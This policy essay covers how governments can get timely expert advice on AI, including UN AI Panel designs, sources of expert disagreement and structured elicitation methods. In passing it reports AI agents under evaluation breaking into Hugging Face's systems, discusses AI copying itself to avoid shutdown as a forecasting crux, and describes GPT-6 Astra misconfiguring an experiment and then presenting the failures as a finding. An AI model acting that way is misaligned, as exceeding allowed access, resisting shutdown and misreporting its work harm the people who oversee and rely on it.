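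### A request with a two-week deadline

Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that its unreleased model can take control of a water-treatment plant's software without human help. A minister wants advice by 15 March on whether the claim is true, whether models that anyone can download will be able to do the same within six months, and whether water companies should disconnect their control systems in the meantime.

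An institute with access to the model could test the claim, though it would need a realistic copy of a plant's software. Forecasting how soon other models will catch up requires people who know the wider field. The advice on disconnecting depends on engineers who know how long a plant can run on manual control and what might go wrong while it does. The minister then has to decide whether the protection is worth the drawbacks.

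The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already faced a real case of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an investigation in August. The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about two months after the break-in, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

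The brief identified three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. It found that all three had been present in the incident, but distinguished this from what more capable agents might do later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. A legislator could use that analysis to draft a law on AI agents, but it would have arrived six weeks too late for a minister who had two weeks to protect the water supply.

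The Panel may need less than two months. It released the brief, still unedited, as world leaders gathered in New York, so the brief may have been nearly ready earlier. It was also the Panel's first attempt. Another brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, appears in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN library entry dated 20 November. Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, a necessary tradeoff for publishing between reports.

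### More government involvement

Oweke argues for a closer link with governments on the grounds that policymakers tend to ignore scientists who work in complete isolation from them. Governments that help to frame the questions are more likely to care about the answers. The only current formal link is a dialogue between the co-chairs and the General Assembly, held up to twice a year. At the June 2026 dialogue, each country speaking for itself had three minutes.

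If governments had to approve the advisory body's text, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body could not realistically answer a request within two weeks. Even the more flexible biodiversity panel, IPBES, takes about three years to complete an assessment. Governments might also soften findings that embarrass them or their companies.

The developing countries made a more modest proposal in the negotiations. They wanted states to guide the Panel's administration and governance and to have more say over nominations. States could do both without seeing drafts or delaying urgent briefs. The proposal would make the Panel more responsive to countries with little AI industry, whose trust matters if the findings are to be used outside the few states that build frontier models. But governments that control rules and nominations can end up controlling findings, as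 may have happened when MAFF chose its BSE advisers. A published list of what governments may and may not decide would reduce that risk.

### Oxford's layered panel

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative while states were still negotiating. They tried to combine political backing with speed by assigning each to a different layer of the panel. They proposed a council of 40 member states, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to government or industry, and four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each. Up to three members of each working group could have industry ties, to keep the groups' information current.

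The experts would write the annual report, and the council would approve it. A state that disliked a passage could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states, whereas at the climate panel a single determined government can hold up a sentence. Approving the whole report would also take a two-thirds majority, so 14 states acting together could block it.

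The water-plant request would go to a working group, which would consult the expert committee before issuing a final report. The group could release a preliminary report on its own authority, without waiting for the committee's monthly meeting or the council's, which would take place only three times a year. The group would meet every two weeks, so it would need extra sessions to finish by 15 March. It would decide by consensus, which could let one member delay the report. The proposal tries to prevent this by having groups include every credible position.

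This is the best of the four designs for urgent international work, because it sets rules for who can publish early and under what label. It is also the most complicated, with as many as 100 experts to recruit. States adopted a much simpler version. They kept 40 seats but gave them to individual experts, and dropped the council and the separate committee.

### Carnegie's two tracks

Pouget and colleagues, writing after a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, doubted that one body could do everything. They wanted the UN to run a broad assessment over several years, with governments deeply involved, and independent scientists to write a separate yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The two groups would share advisers and information but publish separately, so that a political dispute at the UN could not delay the scientists' report.

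They compared three possible hosts for the scientists' report. They thought the network of testing institutes had good technical knowledge but too few member countries. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, had long experience with yearly expert reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, looked more independent and inclusive, but its funding came project by project.

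The UN did roughly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues had advised. Scientists lead its Panel, which works to a yearly schedule, and governments have little part in it. There are now two international scientist-led assessments of AI and none in which states take part as they do in the climate panel. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might say too little about AI risks and gain little political legitimacy. So far the concern about risks looks wrong, since the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. The US vote against the Panel lends some support to the concern about legitimacy, though the US might have objected even more strongly to a body that gave other governments a say over AI.

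Neither track would produce an answer for the minister by 15 March, because both produce periodic reports. But a good annual report would already have explained how models attack industrial software and how long open models usually take to match the leading ones, and the minister's advisers could start from there.

### Consensus through a research conference

Many people produce evidence on AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that no established process helped researchers reach agreement. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, should help them do so.

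The proposal begins with three inexpensive trials. A standing working group would lead discussions all year and report at the conference each December. A special track would invite papers that explain why studies conflict or that survey what researchers think. Debates would address open disputes, and surveys before and after the conference would measure how far researchers agreed. Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which tests of a model are reliable and whether the computing power used in training is a good basis for deciding which models to regulate.

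Many researchers would object that the conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani answers that its members already publish on policy and that the proposed topics depend on scientific knowledge. Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much, to which Bommasani replies that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure progress. That is plausible for tests and thresholds but much less so for the chance of a catastrophe, and Bommasani concedes that seeking consensus can lead a group to neglect extreme possibilities. The conference also depends heavily on industry money, but Bommasani thinks it can manage this dependence with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers.

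In early March the conference would be nine months away. The working group could survey researchers quickly, but most of them would know no more about the unreleased model than the minister. The proposal would help much more if it had been running for a year. If researchers had already agreed on a test for whether a model can take over industrial software, the institute would not have to spend the first week inventing one.

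### Meeting the deadline

A government with its own testing institute should therefore use it together with a small emergency group. The institute could test the model from 2 to 8 March. Meanwhile, the group, which would include water engineers, could examine how quickly other models might catch up and what disconnection would involve. The group could then study the test results and send its advice on 12 March, leaving the minister three days to question it. This works only if officials have already arranged access to models, chosen the engineers and settled on a test.

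Most countries have no such institute. They would have to rely on what an ally tells them or wait for an international body, so a faster procedure at the UN AI Panel would help them most. The Panel could create this procedure without asking the General Assembly, because the resolution lets it issue briefs when it sees fit and consult outside experts. It could authorise five members to publish a provisional note within 14 days, with any objections from colleagues attached. The note would lapse on a set date unless the full Panel confirmed it. The five members would still have no right to inspect the model, so the note's value would depend on whether a developer or a national institute shared its results.

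## Finding out why AI experts disagree

A provisional note with objections attached would show a minister that experts disagree about AI, but the minister also needs to know why. An official can clear up a disagreement in an afternoon if two experts have defined a word differently, whereas a disagreement about how quickly societies change may still be unresolved when the government leaves office.

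### How wide the spread is

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

Surveys show where less famous researchers stand between these extremes. The most widely quoted figures still come from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those they had invited. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high answers raised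 the mean to 16.2%. An official could make the same survey sound three times as alarming by quoting the mean instead of the median. The low response rate is another reason for doubt, because people who worry about AI may have been more or less willing than others to reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month, the institute questions computer scientists, economists, and specialists from industry and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

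In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all non-physical work better than skilled professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the typical expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

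The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast but leaves out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it does not pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from many people do not multiply exactly. The institute's summary also defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while a footnote requires it to beat the best humans and does not mention cost. An adviser who quotes "AGI by 2050" should state the definition and the condition.

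The panel also forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI will reach level 8 or above, and superforecasters gave about 66%. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, though most individuals moved by less than one level.

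These panellists disagree less about AI's progress than the catastrophe figures might suggest. A person can expect very capable AI and still think it unlikely to kill everyone. Again assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert does.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Researchers at Harvard asked people at a public event on AI risk a question about catastrophe nearly identical to one in the earlier survey of researchers. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the median in that survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a note about "unimpeded" AI development, people picked from bands instead of writing a number,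 and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey. The comparison cannot separate these causes, so it does not show that expert opinion changed.

Different groups of experts sometimes give similar answers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a survey from 2012 and 2013, compared people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and a group of the most-cited AI researchers. Each group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050. The mean dates were later, from 2072 to 2097, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so a few very late answers raised the means considerably.

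People who are experts in building AI may not be experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed experts and found that those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an advisory body can at least ask its members which arguments they have studied before it counts their votes.

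The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. The dates should have been close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

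Some changes of wording matter less. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked some people how likely AI was to have subjective experience by a given year, and others in which year the likelihood would reach a given level. The answers did not differ significantly. This is one test on an unusual subject, but it suggests officials should worry more about which event a question describes than about the format of the answer.

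People use "doom", like "catastrophe", to mean different events, from extinction to permanent disempowerment, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. Time limits seem to affect estimates less than one might expect. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer to the extinction question was 14.4% when it covered only the next 100 years and 16.2% when it had no time limit. Either most respondents thought the danger would come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

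### Eight weeks of structured argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a way to test their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after its 2022 forecasting tournament had revealed large differences between specialists and general forecasters. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical.

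The worried group consisted of specialists suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read background papers, debated online and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

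*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median worried participant initially estimated a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 20%. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason for these small changes.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. Matthews, a journalist who covered the project, argued that a lack of information or exposure to other views could not explain it either, because eight weeks of both had changed so little. That seems right for these 22 people, but the groups also differed in profession and social circle, and two randomly chosen AI researchers might have changed their views more.

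Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their view of the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for danger but said a real demonstration would affect their view. Years of progress without one would reassure the worried group.

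The institute measured a crux by asking each person to forecast the chance of catastrophe if the answer to the crux question was yes, and again if it was no. Its replication package contains these forecasts for every participant. The table illustrates the method with invented numbers. In this example, the worried adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find the capability, while the sceptic thinks the chance is 10%.

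| | Worried adviser | Sceptical adviser | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points | 200 to 1 |
| Evaluators find the capability | 24% | 0.55% | 23.45 points | 44 to 1 |
| They do not find it | 16% | 0.05% | 15.95 points | 320 to 1 |

Each adviser's current forecast is the average of the forecasts they would make after each of the two results, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For the worried adviser, half of 24% plus half of 16% is 20%. The discovery would make the sceptic's forecast more than five times as high, but the two advisers' forecasts would be further apart in percentage points than before. A crux can therefore be well worth investigating even if the result doesn't bring the experts' forecasts closer together.

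In the real project, one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The two groups also had mostly different top cruxes. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power.

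Even a strong crux can fail if its wording is ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether a system only had to start new copies of itself when someone shut one down, or had to break into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder for a model that needs specialised hardware. Participants could easily argue over whether the AI agents' break-in to Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 counted towards a yes.

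The participants agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

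Those dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither assumption is specifically about AI, so a government can't expect a few more meetings on AI to change it. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents the work as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The study is more useful to an adviser for showing what the groups disagree about than for reducing the disagreement.

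### Two accounts of the next decade

Two texts from April 2025 have come to represent opposite views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI agents overtake humans at nearly every task within about two years. An arms race between the United States and China follows in the story (Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, 2025). *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually.

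That July, some of the people behind both texts spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Their essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement that the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini first drafted.

Much of the remaining dispute is about "strong AGI", which the essay defines as AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and act alone at least as well as the best humans. Both sides think AI will spread gradually until strong AGI exists, and that nothing would be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon.

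Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption will be slow because businesses need time to reorganise, and that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are poor measures of how well AI can do real jobs. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that benchmarks differ from real jobs but treats the difference as smaller.

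Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes to the standard of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The sixfold rise suggests that progress is not slow, but the best agent still fell short on more than four in five projects. The index measures what agents can do, so it provides little evidence about how quickly firms will use them.

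The dispute over AI-driven research matters more, because the fast timeline depends on that research speeding up progress. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI systems do all the work of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other things to hold progress back, such as the need to learn from real-world use. They have conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of its panel survey designed around the same idea of AI speeding up AI research.

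METR estimated in its November assessment of Anthropic that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. This estimate is directly relevant to the dispute but does not settle it. The joint essay had already predicted that partial automation would speed up research, though "not dramatically so", and the two sides never agreed how large a speedup would count as dramatic.

They also disagree about safeguards. All of them think alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other controls, such as limits on what a system may do. The *AI 2027* group thinks those controls can work on weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes superhuman. The Hugging Face break-in poses a problem for both views, because one developer's controls failed on systems well short of strong AGI. But it gives no direct evidence about superhuman systems,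 where the two sides differ most.

The points they agree on are useful to a minister who can't wait for the larger dispute to end. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a ban on current AI controlling critical systems autonomously. They also want governments to watch for rapid AI improvement that isn't made public.

However, agreement between opponents does not make a prediction reliable. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the prediction failed in that field more than two years before that date. When opponents share a forecast, advisers should look for what both sides might have missed.

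In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor have since written about why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. They describe the two positions as worldviews, and say that people committed to one have trouble understanding the other. As in the adversarial collaboration, the two sides agreed about much of the near future and disagreed about what would follow, so an observation that clearly favours one side may come late.

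An earlier candidate for a crux comes from *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum discussion in which one participant recalls Narayanan saying that a fairly general personal assistant that worked straight away in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. This is close to a good crux because it has a date and names something people could see. But with a few weeks left, nobody has specified which errands the assistant must manage or how often it may fail.

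### Two models with the same score

Some disputes between AI experts are about measurement, even though they sound like clashes of worldview. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it.

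Epoch also tested both models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard for an employee on average, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested fully met that standard on any task.

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders used the same checklist as for human work, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

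Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that meeting 65% of the checklist items does not put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier items. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager who did not check the set-up might have published a false result.

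Both of Epoch's November measurements can be correct. A single index hides differences between skills. In the previous generation of models, for example, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Many benchmarks also consist of short tasks that a computer can grade, whereas Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and exercise judgement.

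The work test has limits too, as it covers a small number of tasks at one research organisation. A law firm or hospital might rank the models differently, so a minister who wants to know whether a model can help with casework should ask for a test on casework. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. This is reasonable for a test of what remains difficult, but the average score therefore understates how much of the original work AI can do.

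### From a dispute to a dated test

An adviser can turn these lessons into a routine. The adviser first asks each expert the same written question, with the event and the date defined. If the experts still disagree, the adviser works out whether the dispute is about facts, models, definitions or values. Each side then names the question whose answer could change its mind, and the adviser writes down what observation would answer it, who will check and by when.

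The table applies this to five disputes that might reach a minister in December 2026. The tests and deadlines are invented.

| Dispute | Source | Crux | What would settle it | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, another at 0.1% | Definitions, at least in part | Do both mean the same number of deaths by the same year? | Both answer again using one definition | This week |
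| Which of two models drafts better briefings | Measurement | Do benchmark scores carry over to this work? | Staff grade 30 real tasks without knowing which model did them | End of January 2027 |
| Whether AI agents will soon replace many office workers | Models | Will agents still need constant checking? | Agents complete half of a fixed set of freelance projects to a client's standard, and a tenth of large firms use such work unchecked | End of 2028 |
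| Whether AI-driven research will cause runaway progress | Models | Do real-world experiments hold it back? | AI does nearly all the research at one developer, and an outside evaluator measures whether progress is at least five times as fast as in 2024 | End of 2029 |
| How much delay is worth a given cut in risk | Values | None that evidence can answer | The minister decides and gives reasons | Before the bill |

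In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho made forecasts of this kind about his own job. He gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding the interactive website of a complex economic model on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. Colleagues can check these forecasts because he named the task and the dates.

The adviser should also ask each side how likely it thinks the observation is. Suppose a believer in fast adoption gives the office-work test a 70% chance of success by the end of 2028 and a sceptic gives it 20%. Success would then favour the believer's view by 3.5 to 1, and failure would favour the sceptic's by about 2.7 to 1. If both had said 60%, the minister could not use the result to judge whose view was more accurate, and the adviser would need a different test.

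Both sides have to accept the test's wording before the result is known. Otherwise the losing side can say, sometimes with good reason, that the test measured the wrong thing. If the minister must decide by March 2027, only the definitions and the choice of model can be settled in time. On the day of the decision, the adviser should mark the two disputes about models as open and give a date for reviewing each.

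## Collecting and combining expert judgements

Experts who have agreed on definitions and identified the cruxes of their disagreement may still give very different probabilities, and a minister who cannot wait has to work with those estimates. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting such judgements and, often, for combining them. It works fairly well for collecting judgements, and governments should use it for this purpose on AI. Combining them is riskier, because when experts are far apart, the choice of formula alone can change the combined estimate more than fourfold.

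### From a question to a set of estimates

As with a crux, the organiser first writes a question that somebody will later be able to answer. If the health service keeps a log of incidents, the question might be "How many English hospitals will postpone operations in 2027 because of a ransomware attack, according to the incident log?"

The next step is to choose the experts. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many elicitations on climate and energy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he advises including every major school of thought in the field, whatever its size, rather than treating the selection like an opinion poll.

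Experts then need training, because knowing a subject does not make them good at judging their own uncertainty. Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions in total, in which the ranges people gave for their answers were too narrow. The same happened in physics, where for over two decades the margin of error on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded the value accepted today.

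Good questioning can widen an expert's range of estimates. In Morgan's example, a colleague who often drives to the airport says the trip takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who give one first tend to stay too close to it.

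Each expert answers privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. The experts then share their reasons and answer again. Morgan often brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result, but more often the expert knows it and distrusts the measurements behind it. The rest of the group would want to hear that before giving their second estimates.

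### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer questions separately. A coordinator collects their answers, sends round a summary without names, and asks everyone to answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applies the method to AI risks. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's uses, identifies reduced social pressure as a major strength. However, people may move towards the group's answer without having learned anything, so convergence is poor evidence that the answer is right.

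The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method in which experts discuss their differences between two rounds of estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Suppose an expert expects 5 to 40 hospitals to postpone operations, with a best guess of 12, and is 70% confident in the range. To compare this with other experts' answers, the organiser can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives a rough 90% range of 3 to 48.

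*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI. The organisers take the median of the first estimates to limit the effect of outliers. They then steer the discussion towards the disagreements. Experts may keep their original answers, and the group does not have to agree.

Collecting expert judgements is slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms with ten risk factors, each of which experts must estimate at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore gives 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, over at least two rounds. The process takes weeks or months, so a minister with a two-week deadline would have to ask far fewer questions.

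### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to test whether an expert is good at estimating, which Delphi and IDEA do not do by themselves. Experts answer the real questions along with seed questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows or will soon learn the true answers. An ice specialist might estimate how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps gained or lost in a given year.

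For each question, the expert usually gives three estimates: the values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The organiser then calculates two scores.

The first is calibration, which Cooke prefers to call statistical accuracy. Over 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest value. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. A simpler version counts only the answers outside the expert's 90% ranges. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert would have two or more such misses 26% of the time, so two misses are only weak evidence of poor calibration. Seven or more misses would happen about once in 110,000 times.

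The second score, informativeness, rises as an expert concentrates probability on a narrower range of values instead of spreading it evenly over everything the panel thinks possible.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Suppose the cut-off is 0.01 and three experts have calibration scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0005, and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3. The products for the first two are 0.5 and 0.3, so they receive 62.5% and 37.5% of the weight. The third expert gave the narrowest ranges but gets no weight because their calibration is below the cut-off.

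When Cooke's method uses a cut-off, experts maximise their expected long-run weight only by stating what they really believe. Robert Clemen asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) whether they also have a reason to be honest on each question. Cooke's proof does not establish this, because it concerns the pattern over many questions.

Finally, the organiser uses the weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges is easier but can give badly misleading results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think almost impossible.

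In one real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, even when all the experts were given equal weight.

### The ice-sheet elicitation

The climate panel's low-confidence case for sea level drew on a formal survey of experts that used Cooke's method. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) report the survey in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They held two-day workshops in early 2018, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. They chose people who had recently published on ice sheets, and tried to balance age, gender and specialism. Nine others declined or could not come.

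The experts discussed what the questions meant, then spent six to eight hours answering them privately. They estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under warming of 2°C and 5°C. They also answered 16 seed questions. On the second day, the organisers showed them preliminary results and invited them to revise their answers, but few did.

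Bamber and colleagues also asked how the processes were linked, for instance how likely extremely high melting in Greenland would be if ice flow there turned out to be extremely high. Including such links raised the estimates by about 15%. A model of AI risk that multiplies the chances of several steps also needs to account for links between them, since an AI system that is unexpectedly good at one step of a cyberattack may well be good at the next.

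Only eight of the 22 experts received any weight. The organisers had set aside the answers of two who misread a definition or baseline, and the other 12 fell below the cut-off of 0.01. The cut-off that maximised the combined score would have left two experts, so the organisers chose a lower one to keep experts from both workshops.

The experts' weighted judgements gave a median estimate that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100 with 5°C of warming, and a 5% chance that they would add more than 178 centimetres. The climate panel's 2013 report had given a likely range of 6 to 35 centimetres for its highest emissions scenario, though the two estimates are only roughly comparable. The experts' uncertainty had grown since a similar exercise in 2012, despite six more years of research.

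The choice of weights can change the combined estimate a great deal. In a trial with nine experts before the workshops, equal weights gave a mean sea-level rise of 62 centimetres at 3°C of warming. Cooke's method, which gave weight to only two of the nine, produced a mean of 34 centimetres. A port that planned its sea wall around the mean would have prepared for nearly twice the rise if it had used equal weights.

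### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so researchers test the method on the seed questions. They calculate weights from some of these questions and see how well the weighted panel answers the rest.

Clemen tested performance weights on 14 studies, and they did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

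The two used different tests. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, which Cooke argues is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is correctly 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the weighted panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head instead gives the missing head the same 32%. Cooke's objection is sound, so Clemen's result is weak evidence against performance weighting.

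Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated performance weights from 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 newer studies and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights won these comparisons on the combined score, and most of the gain came from narrower ranges. Their average calibration on the unused questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A planner who fears the worst case might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give. In the 2012 ice-sheet panel, equal weights did slightly better even on the combined score.

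Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because nobody has a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke and colleagues partly answer this objection. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain how much the real experts differed, so some people are consistently better at seed questions. This does not show that the same people are better at other kinds of questions, which is the harder part of the objection.

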